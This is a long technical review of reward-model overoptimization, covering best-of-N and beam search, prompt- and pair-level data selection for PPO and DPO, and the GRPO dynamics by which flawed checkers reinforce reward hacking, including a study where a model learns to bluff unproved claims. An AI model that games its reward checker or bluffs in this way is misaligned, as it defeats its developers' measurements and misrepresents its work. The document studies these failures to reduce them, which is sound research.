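Best-of-N scores only finished responses, while beam search also selects among partial ones. Beam search samples several first steps of a solution, keeps the highest-scoring ones, samples continuations of them, and repeats until the solutions are complete. The scores usually come from a process reward model, which rates each step.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared best-of-N with beam search on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, using Google's PaLM 2, which is now several generations old. They sorted the problems into five equal bins by solve rate, estimated from 2,048 responses to each problem, and gave each method 4, 16, 64 or 256 generations per problem. On the two easiest bins, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, but best-of-N did not. On the next two bins,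 accuracy rose, and beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest bin, neither method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues suggest that the reward model already judges most responses to easy problems correctly, so further search mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the reward model has learned to score highly. On harder problems, the language model seldom finds the right answer unaided, and search can guide it there. Some of the solutions that search favoured ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, which simulates a few steps ahead before scoring each candidate, was the strongest optimizer they tried, but it generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

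The solve rate also limits how much damage selection can do. Suppose that correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, and the score's noise has a variance of 0.25 on every prompt. Reliability is then 0.50 on a prompt with a solve rate of 50%, but only 0.16 at 95%, because nearly all the responses are correct and the differences in score are mostly noise. Reliability is just as low at 5%, but bad selection can lower accuracy by up to 95 percentage points on the easy prompt and by at most 5 on the hard one. Some of the contrast between the bins may therefore reflect only how far accuracy could fall.

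The version of best-of-N in this experiment was also unusually robust. It added up the scores of all responses with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This made it partly a majority vote, and the majority is usually right on easy problems.

Choosing the best search method separately for each bin of problems nearly outperformed best-of-N with a quarter of the generations, 16 instead of 64. At low budgets, sorting the problems by the reward model's average score, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, worked about as well. At higher budgets, sorting them this way lost some of the benefit.

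Later studies of beam search mostly report averages over all questions, so they neither confirm nor contradict the split by difficulty. They do show that results depend heavily on the scorer. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With a process reward model, four beams raised accuracy over a single sample by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points, and the weakest model gained the most. When the models instead scored the steps by their own confidence in the text, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the others. Four beams meant choosing among only 16 candidates at each step, and wider searches required too much compute to run. The gains therefore don't rule out a decline at budgets as large as 256.

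Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions and found that accuracy stayed flat or fell as the number of beams increased. They ranked the beams by the model's own probabilities, so their result is evidence about model confidence and doesn't test overoptimization of a learned reward.

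Dalal and colleagues also derived a limit on the number of candidates worth comparing,

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)),

where Δ is the difference in true quality between a correct and an incorrect candidate, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. The limit is fewer than three candidates when Δ equals σ, and 91 when Δ is three times σ. But the derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however large the pool. With a fixed solve rate, a larger pool contains more correct candidates too, and normally distributed noise of the same size on every candidate never makes best-of-N worse as N grows. The formula is therefore a worst case. The declines that Dalal and colleagues measured with model confidence probably have another cause, such as fluent but wrong steps that the models were confident about.

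### The best N for a single prompt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-N one prompt at a time. In their theory, two properties of a prompt x matter:

- **reward error**, ε²(x), the average squared difference between the proxy reward and the true reward over the fixed model's responses
- **coverage**, C(x), the average of π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π\*, a better policy that best-of-N is trying to match.

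If π\* is the fixed model restricted to its correct answers, C is 1 divided by the solve rate, so C is 2 when the solve rate is 50% and 100 when it is 1%. A large C means good responses are rare.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-N falls short of π\* by at most

C(x) · log(1/ε(x)) / N + √(N · ε²(x)).

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a bad response that the proxy overrates. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the sum is smallest when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3). The best N therefore quadruples if the solve rate falls to an eighth, and drops to a quarter if ε becomes eight times as large.

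With equal reward error, hard prompts can therefore benefit from more selection than easy ones, which fits the results of Snell and colleagues. But finding the best N for a prompt requires knowing its reward error, which can't be measured without the true rewards. Huang and colleagues concede that it may be impossible in practice to know where the decline begins, especially for individual prompts. The error measure is also cruder than necessary, since adding the same amount to every response's score would increase ε² without changing which response best-of-N returns.

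Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, controls caution and the number of samples separately. It multiplies the model's probability for each response by the weight

max(0, (r̂ − λ) / β),

where r̂ is the proxy reward, β sets the level of caution, and λ is a cutoff that the method calculates for each prompt so that the average weight is 1. The method rejects responses below the cutoff. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line, whereas under a KL penalty it would rise exponentially.

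Suppose the scores on a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, and the top-scoring response becomes only ten times as likely as before. More samples give a more accurate estimate of the cutoff but don't raise it. Best-of-1,000, by contrast, would almost always return a response from the top 1%. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a given β, the true reward under their method can't drop below a certain level however large N becomes. But the ideal β is about ε/√C, so it too varies by prompt and depends on the unknown reward error.

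The experiments compared best-of-N and inference-time pessimism on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with about 20,000 responses per problem and four reward models. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single response, for the smallest and largest reward models. Best-of-N used N = 8,192, and inference-time pessimism used up to the same number of samples.

| Model | Smallest reward model: best-of-N | Smallest: pessimism | Largest reward model: best-of-N | Largest: pessimism |
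|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N first improved accuracy and then, at large N, reduced it below that of a single response. Pessimism prevented this drop, but with a good reward model it improved accuracy less than best-of-N did, most clearly for Mistral-7B. The comparison also favours pessimism, since the researchers reported its best β but didn't tune N. When they tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well. They suspect this is because, in their theory, best-of-N does unusually well when answers are either right or wrong.

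### How good the highest-scoring responses are

The average error over all responses reveals little about the few that best-of-N might return. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, instead describe a reward model by a curve Q(u), the average true reward of responses whose score is at quantile u for their prompt. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

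As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) moves towards the top of the ranking. At N = 64, about half of it is above the 99th percentile.

Suppose the correct responses make up 40% of the bottom half of the reward model's ranking, 80% of those between the median and the 99th percentile, and only 20% of the top 1%. Accuracy is 59% for a single response, rises to 76% at N = 6, and then falls to 52% at N = 64 and 25% at N = 256. The flaw affects one response in a hundred, so a test of the reward model on random pairs of responses would barely detect it.

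The shape of Q near the top depends on the kind of error in the scores. Gui and colleagues analyse a bounded true reward with independent errors. Suppose correct answers to a prompt have a true reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If the errors are normally distributed, a correct answer is much more likely than a wrong one to get an extremely high score, and accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails decay exponentially, a correct answer is more likely to get an extreme score only by a fixed factor, which is about 2.7 if the errors have a scale of 1. Accuracy then levels off at 73% for a prompt with a 50% solve rate and 23% for one with a 10% solve rate. With heavy-tailed errors, correct and wrong answers eventually become equally likely to get an extreme score, and accuracy returns to the solve rate, much as it does for policies that exploit heavy tails under a KL penalty.

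Even normal errors can reduce accuracy below the solve rate if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. In simulations with such errors, accuracy still fell as N increased for some reward models that ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly.

Such failures were rare on real responses. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than average, and all six involved code generation. Only one combination showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy, with a peak at N = 2 and a loss of 5.9 points by N = 32. In three others, selection was harmful from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. In a separate experiment with 256 responses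 per problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline on MATH or GSM8K when given both the question and the answer.

These results are compatible with the GSM8K declines that Huang and colleagues found with a small, older reward model and thousands of samples. A pool of 32 responses is too small to show what would happen at N = 1,000. Size alone doesn't protect a reward model from failing, since one of those that failed on code had 340 billion parameters.

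Gui and colleagues then tested whether capping N would help. For each combination of task and reward model, they used part of the data to check the top four responses and, if these were worse than average, to choose a cap. They measured the effect on the rest of the data. Compared with always using N = 32, capping raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six bad ones. A softer selection rule, which favors high-ranked responses but doesn't always pick the top one, did about as well. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help nearly as well as the top-four check did.

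The caps support adjusting optimization pressure by task, but they provide little evidence about single prompts. Each cap applies to a whole task, and a task's average accuracy can rise with N while accuracy falls on some of its prompts.

### Falling accuracy on some prompts behind a rising average

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada looked for such prompts in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). They treat best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. If the scores of both kinds of response are normally distributed, the difference in average score decides which one wins at small N, and the difference in spread decides it at large N.

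| | Correct answers' scores more spread out | Wrong answers' scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then recovers | Accuracy keeps falling |

When accuracy rises and then falls, the turn comes at roughly

N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

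where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w are those of the wrong answers' scores. With means 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the turn comes at about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 2, it comes at about 7. Prompts with similar average scores can therefore differ enormously in how much selection they tolerate.

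The researchers used reward models to score a public dataset of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, the wrong answers' scores also had the larger variance, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall. The fall may begin only at budgets far larger than those tested, so accuracy didn't necessarily drop in all of these cases during the experiments.

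With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. On the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%. Some of this contrast probably arises because that subset was selected for cases that went wrong. At N = 8,192 out of a pool of 10,000, the result on one problem depends on a handful of top-scoring responses, and a single overrated wrong answer can change it from correct to incorrect. Still, using the same N for all problems clearly made it too large for some.

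Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule for individual prompts that doesn't need to know the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the other distribution is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. With a maximum of 8,192 samples, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of the samples for the four reward models in their detailed comparison, and changed overall accuracy at that budget by between −0.1 and +0.7 points. It helped more on the reward-hacking cases, raising accuracy from 5% to 9% with the reward model described above, though this was still well below the 16% at N = 32.

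This is direct evidence that developers can adjust selection pressure by prompt, though the main benefit was that sampling took less compute. The rule also uses only the scores to identify correct responses. In 11% of cases the wrong answers had the higher average score, so the rule would mistake them for the correct ones. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores, a simpler measure that also doesn't account for correctness, poorly predicted where a cap would help.

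HedgeTune, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses true rewards instead. A developer obtains them for a sample of responses, perhaps from a more expensive judge, and HedgeTune finds the N beyond which the average true reward stops improving. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N that picks one of the N responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. The researchers tested it on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences. Where overoptimization occurred, HedgeTune found the peak in true reward. Some proxies conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for those it was best not to select among responses.

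The algorithm produces one setting for the whole set of prompts. Tuning the setting for each prompt would require true rewards for many responses to every prompt, and with those the developer could just return the response with the highest true reward. HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but the theorem needs a further condition. In the example above with the flawed top 1%, suppose the top 0.01% of responses were 90% correct. Accuracy would fall to about 24% near N = 440 and then rise to 81% by N = 20,000. Gui and colleagues prove a safer version, in which V(N) can't have more turning points than Q.

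### Differences from training

A fixed model produces only responses that are already reasonably likely. At N = 8,192, a flawed response with a probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing among the samples. Reinforcement learning can make such a response common by reinforcing it, or partial versions of it, over thousands of updates. A reward model that looks safe under best-of-N may therefore still fail when used for reinforcement learning.

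Snell and colleagues found that beam search hurt performance on easy problems. Their experiment doesn't show whether training would put strong optimization pressure on those problems, because that pressure depends on how widely the proxy rewards are spread.

These experiments also cannot show how a flaw spreads. The repetitive endings that beam search found on one problem had no effect on the next, whereas training could carry them over from easy problems to hard ones, where selection alone would rarely have found them. Solve rates also change during training, so a penalty based on a problem's initial difficulty could become outdated.

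## Training runs on learned preferences

When the reward is learned from preferences, most training prompts have no answer key, so they have no solve rate. To find where training does damage, researchers have instead sorted prompts by reward score, or preference pairs by how hard the two responses are to tell apart.

Anthropic's 2022 RLHF study gave an early reason to distrust high scores. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the study compared scores from the preference model used in training with scores from a separate test model. The two agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the training model scored the policy too highly. Larger preference models were more robust. Because the comparison used averages, it doesn't show whether the inflated scores were concentrated on certain prompts.

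### Five million new prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million new prompts to their set of one million for PPO, but performance did not improve.

Their rewards for some reasoning tasks came from programs that checked the answers. For other tasks, a generative reward model, a language model acting as a judge, compared each response with a reference answer. The reference was the correct answer where one was known. For tasks such as creative writing and role play, it was the best of several responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. A score of 0.5 meant the response was as good as the reference.

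About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The model is unlikely to have really beaten the references that often, since those were either known to be correct or already the best of several attempts. When the researchers read the responses, they found more frequent and more severe reward hacking at higher scores. This is the study's most direct evidence about which prompts overoptimization affects most, although it comes from manual inspection and not from a measured rate of hacking at each score.

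Their remedy, Pre-PPO, scores the new prompts before PPO starts and keeps the lowest-scoring 10%. It normalizes scores within each domain so that domains with generally low scores don't dominate the selection. Pre-PPO removes high-scoring prompts, while other methods keep them and flatten the top of the reward scale. The team also put mathematics and coding prompts early in training, partly so that the model could reach its best performance on the other tasks before reward hacking began.

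Shen and colleagues compared the combination with PPO on the original million prompts, using models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. On their first test set, the overall score rose by 1.1 points for both models, to 38.8 for the smaller and 50.8 for the larger. On a harder test set, it rose by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. The largest significant gains were in science and mathematics (3.9 points for the larger model on the harder test) and coding (3.2 points for the larger model on the first test).

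Pre-PPO accounted for most of the improvement. On the harder test, Pre-PPO alone raised the larger model's score from 34.0 to 35.1, and the early emphasis on mathematics and coding added only 0.3. The prompts were selected using the smaller model, so the selection carried over to a model six times the size. In the smaller model's own runs, Pre-PPO made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. The baseline then levelled off, while the Pre-PPO run kept improving until step 4,000.

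This timing fits another of their measurements. On tasks checked by a program, test scores rose throughout training. With a generative reward model that saw the correct answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, or a generative one that saw only another model's response, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. The tasks differed as well as the rewards, so this isn't a controlled comparison of reward models, but the order fits the idea that the reward's reliability determines how much optimization a prompt can take.

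### What a high score can mean

A prompt may score above parity because the model already answers it well, or because the reward model overrates the answer. Training on the first kind of prompt wastes compute, whereas training on the second makes the model worse by teaching it to exploit the reward model's error. Pre-PPO discards both kinds, so its overall gain doesn't show which removal mattered. Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% reduced performance, but it brought in more prompts of both kinds. To separate the explanations, the researchers would need to train on high-scoring prompts whose responses people had confirmed to be good. Training on a random tenth of the new prompts would show how much of the benefit came from using fewer of them.

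One ablation partly separates the two. When Shen and colleagues put back the mathematics and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had excluded, overall performance improved slightly. A high score on these tasks is more likely to be deserved, because the reward model is given the correct answer. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from high-scoring prompts in areas such as creative writing and role play, where it is not given one.

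The researchers' own explanation is based on how much the responses to a prompt differ. They sampled five responses per prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Pre-PPO mostly excluded prompts with large edit distances in creative writing and role play, and prompts with small ones in mathematics and logic. They suggest that learning coarse differences early makes it harder for the model to learn fine ones later.

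Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the excluded creative prompts combined strong optimization pressure with an unreliable reward. Without a correct answer to refer to, the generative reward model gave very different scores only to responses whose text was very different. The creative prompts therefore probably had the most widely spread scores as well as the highest. With a single β for all prompts, a wider spread moves the model further from the reference policy. Shen and colleagues found that responses to creative prompts stayed more varied with their method than with the baseline, which is consistent with less pressure on those prompts. They didn't report KL divergence by prompt, which would test the explanation directly.

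A high reward score doesn't reliably indicate an easy prompt. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that, in open preference datasets, reward scores tended to rise with query difficulty for both chosen and rejected responses, though a code preference dataset was a notable exception. Removing high-scoring prompts from such datasets without normalizing by domain could remove many of the hard ones.

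### Preference pairs that models learn late

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the obvious way to filter its data is by pair. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that overly difficult pairs harm the model because they exceed its capacity. They first measured a pair's difficulty by the step at which a model learns it without training on it. They counted a pair as learned once the implicit reward, DPO's β-scaled log-ratio, stayed at least 0.4 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. Across 40 runs with four models, the models learned the pairs in a very consistent order.

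Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so they used the DPO loss on held-out pairs as a substitute. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other. They did this three times, training six models in total, and averaged the three losses for each pair. The correlation between the averaged loss and the learning step was about 0.93.

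The main experiments used Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-7k. Training on the difficult pairs in UltraFeedback reduced the win rate by an average of 9.4%. The paper's method, Selective DPO, keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest loss and trains on it from easy to hard. Selective DPO raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama. Most of the benefit came from leaving out difficult pairs, since the easy ones worked about as well in random order.

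Tests with Qwen models on Argilla-7k give some support to the capacity explanation. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. If wrong labels were the only problem, there would be no obvious reason for a larger model to benefit from more of the difficult pairs.

But wrong labels are probably part of the cause. Gao, Li and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and saw no improvement, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. If only some of those labels were wrong, though, flipping them all would have corrected some and corrupted others. They print three of the hardest pairs and consider two of them mislabelled. In one of the two, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the "preferred" response adds a long description of a ferry route.

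DPO also handles close pairs badly, even when the label is defensible. If 55% of labelers would choose one response, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of only 0.2. But a single label per pair doesn't show how close the vote would have been, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so DPO pushes the two responses apart as if the preference were clear. DPO is then optimizing strongly for an unreliable signal, but this isn't necessarily overoptimization in the usual sense, because a wrong label can lower quality from the first step.

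### The opposite rule

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on difficult preference pairs, which they define as those with a small implicit reward gap. This gap is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, calculated with an existing DPO model and the model it was trained from. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and train a different model on them.

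This is almost the same sense of difficulty. Gao, Li and colleagues use the loss −log σ(gap), which rises whenever the gap falls. Given the same selector model, the two methods would therefore rank the pairs identically but keep opposite ends of the list.

Qi and colleagues justify their choice with the gradient of the DPO loss, which contains the factor σ(−gap). Among pairs with gaps of zero or more, this factor is largest at zero, so the closest pairs give the strongest training signal. But the gap in that formula is computed from the model being trained, which is identical to its reference policy at the start of DPO, so every pair begins with a gap of zero and a factor of ½. The argument therefore applies to the selector's gaps only if they predict how the new model will develop.

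The rule also sorts by the signed gap, so it puts the pairs with the most negative gaps first. A negative gap means that the selector disagrees with the label. If the selector disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every pair in the selected tenth has a negative gap. The model may learn a lot from these pairs if the labels are right, but it learns the wrong preference from any that are mislabelled.

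Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example of a mislabelled pair. A reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The signed implicit gap of −5.5 would rank this pair near the top for selection under the rule of Qi and colleagues, whereas Selective DPO would discard it. Huang, Wu and colleagues instead subtract the absolute implicit gap from the absolute reward-model gap, to favour pairs that the reward model scores far apart and the language model does not yet. This pair scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

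Even so, Qi and colleagues report gains. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from four datasets and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on the selected tenth gave a higher win rate than training on a random tenth for all four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points, and a higher win rate than training on the full dataset. Their rule also outperformed a version of Selective DPO, but that version kept only 10% of the data. Selective DPO was designed to keep about half, and its developers had warned that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs.

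In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) directly tested positive, near-zero and negative gaps. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs, chosen by implicit reward gap, from each of three datasets. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Summaries (TL;DR) | Dialogue (HH) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
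| Most positive gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Gaps near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative gaps | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with the most negative gaps did great damage on every dataset, and pairs near zero were slightly worse than random ones. These results contradict the recommendation to select the smallest gaps, but they don't fully support selecting the largest, because the most positive gaps gave poor results on summaries. The most consistent method combined implicit gaps with a separate reward model's gaps and kept pairs that were clear by both measures, with win rates of 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7%. Agreement between two different signals is some evidence that the label is reliable, which neither signal provides alone.

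Deng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, as did Qi and colleagues, so a difference in datasets can't explain the conflict. But Deng and colleagues trained their selector on 2,000 pairs from the dataset, while Qi and colleagues used a larger model that others had already aligned. The share of the data also differed, with 2,000 pairs making up only about 3% of UltraFeedback. The most extreme 3% may consist largely of errors even if the next few percent are useful.

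One result from Qi and colleagues is consistent with this. Reward models trained on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps in the human-labelled SHP dataset reached 70.6% accuracy on a standard benchmark, but those trained on the smallest 5% reached only 62.8%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and the method reached 73.3% with about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The remaining conflict is over whether moderately small gaps help, which may depend on how the pairs are selected and on the quality of the labels.

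### Close ratings and good responses

Other studies define a hard pair by the ratings of its two responses. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in rating and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. DPO did worse when trained on pairs with smaller differences. Pairs with similar ratings may not be the ones that Selective DPO removes. Gao, Li and colleagues found that rating differences and reward-model gaps overlapped heavily across their easy, medium and difficult groups, and Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit gaps and a reward model's gaps.

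Pang and colleagues kept the close pairs. After DPO on the other pairs, they trained the model to imitate only the preferred response in each close pair. When they treated about a tenth of the dataset this way, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate (which adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer responses) on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, up from 9.4% with ordinary DPO. When they treated about half the dataset this way, it fell to 3.8%.

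The improvement makes sense if a close pair contains two good responses, because either one is worth imitating even though the comparison between them is nearly useless. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly concludes that the quality of the preferred response matters more for DPO than the quality of the rejected one. Deleting a pair because its comparison is unreliable can therefore remove a useful example.

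### Independent measures of quality

Most of these comparisons rely on language-model judges, which may share the biases of the training labels. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and the judges in the studies above were also versions of GPT-4. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, a model that learns to write them will score well in both training and testing.

This seems to have affected Selective DPO, whose developers acknowledge that it favours longer responses. Pang and colleagues retested it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the ordinary win rate from DPO's 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 9.4% to 8.9%. On Mistral-7B, the ordinary rate rose by less than a percentage point and the length-controlled rate fell. Pang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the original study had also found smaller gains after controlling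 for length.

GSM8K's mathematics problems have known answers, so they provide a more independent test. All four models scored lower on them after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. The drop was small for Gemma, but Mistral fell from 30.4% to 14.5%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute part of this to answers in the wrong format, and part to the removal of difficult pairs, many of which involve mathematics. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. The filter had evidently removed some hard tasks whose preference labels were useful for training.

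Qi and colleagues' results on SHP are also more independent than those on UltraFeedback, because people supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the trained model. On SHP, the selected tenth of the data beat a random tenth by about 1.3 points but scored almost the same as the full dataset.

Shen and colleagues had people evaluate their larger model, which is the most independent check on overall quality in any of these studies. The overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01). By category, only the gain in science and mathematics was statistically significant. In creative writing, where Pre-PPO had removed the prompts most likely to lead to reward hacking, the score rose by 2.5 points (p = 0.09). The human evaluations confirm that the combined changes improved the model, but they provide weaker evidence that removing exploited prompts was the reason.

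## Harder tasks and the rate of reward hacking

Shen and colleagues found more reward hacking with learned rewards on prompts whose responses scored high. When a program with a known flaw checks the answers, the pattern seems to reverse, and models hack more on tasks they rarely solve. These findings are compatible because a high score from a reward model can itself be the error, whereas a low solve rate means that legitimate attempts seldom earn the reward, so a model gains more reward by taking a shortcut.

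However, the experiments differ in what they vary and when they measure hacking. Some make the task harder to do honestly, while others make the exploit harder to find or carry out, which tends to have the opposite effect. Some count the hacks a model learns during reinforcement learning, while others test models after training. A KL penalty can act directly only on what a model learns during training.

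### How strongly training reinforces a hack

Suppose that a checker gives a reward of 1 to correct responses and to hacked ones, and 0 to the rest. If the model solves a prompt with probability p and hacks it with probability h, the average reward in a GRPO group is about p + h. The advantage of a hacked response, meaning its reward minus the average, is therefore

1 − p − h.

The table shows the result for a hack rate of 1%.

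| Solve rate | Advantage of a hacked response | Hacks as a share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.1% |

Training reinforces a hacked response about ten times as strongly when the prompt's solve rate is 5% as when it is 90%. The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which makes it about 4.0 at the 5% solve rate and 0.3 at 90%, a ratio of about thirteen. Chance also matters early in training, because at a hack rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain a hack.

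Correct responses have the same advantage as hacked ones, so this calculation doesn't show that hacks will displace correct answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rate at which one of two equally rewarded responses gains on the other when each prompt has its own parameters. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes in proportion to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

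where π₁ and π₂ are the two probabilities and V is the share of responses that the checker accepts, here p + h. The more common response pulls ahead. If a prompt has one correct response with a probability of 5% and one hack with a probability of 1%, the correct response wins, even though the prompt is hard. The hack wins only if it starts out more common than the correct response, which is most likely on prompts that the model almost never solves.

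The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective keeps the probability ratio between equally rewarded responses the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If training reached this solution, the last column of the table would not change, and a larger β on the hard prompt would limit the increase in both correct answers and hacks.

Comparing hacks only with correct answers leaves out the honest attempts that fail. A response often commits to an approach before it is clear whether the approach will work, so training also reinforces or discourages the approach as a whole. Let q be the success rate of honest attempts, and suppose that a hack always works. The average advantage is (1 − h)(1 − q) for a hack, which equals the 1 − p − h above, and −h(1 − q) for an honest attempt. Honest attempts therefore become less common whenever their success rate is below 100%, and they decline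 faster on harder prompts.

A developer can shift the balance between honest attempts and hacks by rewarding correct answers more than hacks, if the checker can tell some of them apart. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyzes a case in which a hack always receives reward b and a correct answer receives reward r. Honest attempts have the higher average advantage when q·r/b is greater than 1, where q is the probability that an honest attempt is correct.

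Their main test used logic puzzles in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The reward was b for claiming without proof that it does, and r for validly demonstrating that it doesn't. When the statement didn't follow, the unproved claim was a bluff that always earned b. With r set at 1.39 times b, a model whose demonstrations were valid 66% of the time started at 0.92 (0.66 × 1.39), just below the threshold of 1. In three runs, its share of honest answers fell from 94% to between 4% and 15% by step 40, and had recovered only to between 20% and 47% by step 160. The researchers then used separate training to raise the success rate to 77%, which put the model at 1.07 with the same rewards. All three runs from there ended with 78% to 82% honest answers. The extra training had also made the model's answers more stable on puzzles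 where the statement did follow, so the success rate may not explain the whole difference.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested how much improvement during training matters by running a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that improving brought no extra reward. They compared nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold. All nine runs with random rewards ended in bluffing. Of the nine with the real checker, five ended mostly honest after a sharp early drop in honesty, and two ended in between. A prompt that is hard at the start of training can therefore become safe if the model learns the task before hacks replace its honest attempts.

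### Hacks that work on many prompts

Reinforcing a behavior on one prompt also affects how a language model responds to others. If the checker rejects a hack, the hack's advantage is minus the prompt's pass rate, so it is −0.90 on an easy prompt with a 90% pass rate and −0.05 on a hard one with a 5% pass rate. When the checker catches the hack, training therefore discourages it much more strongly on easy prompts than on hard ones.

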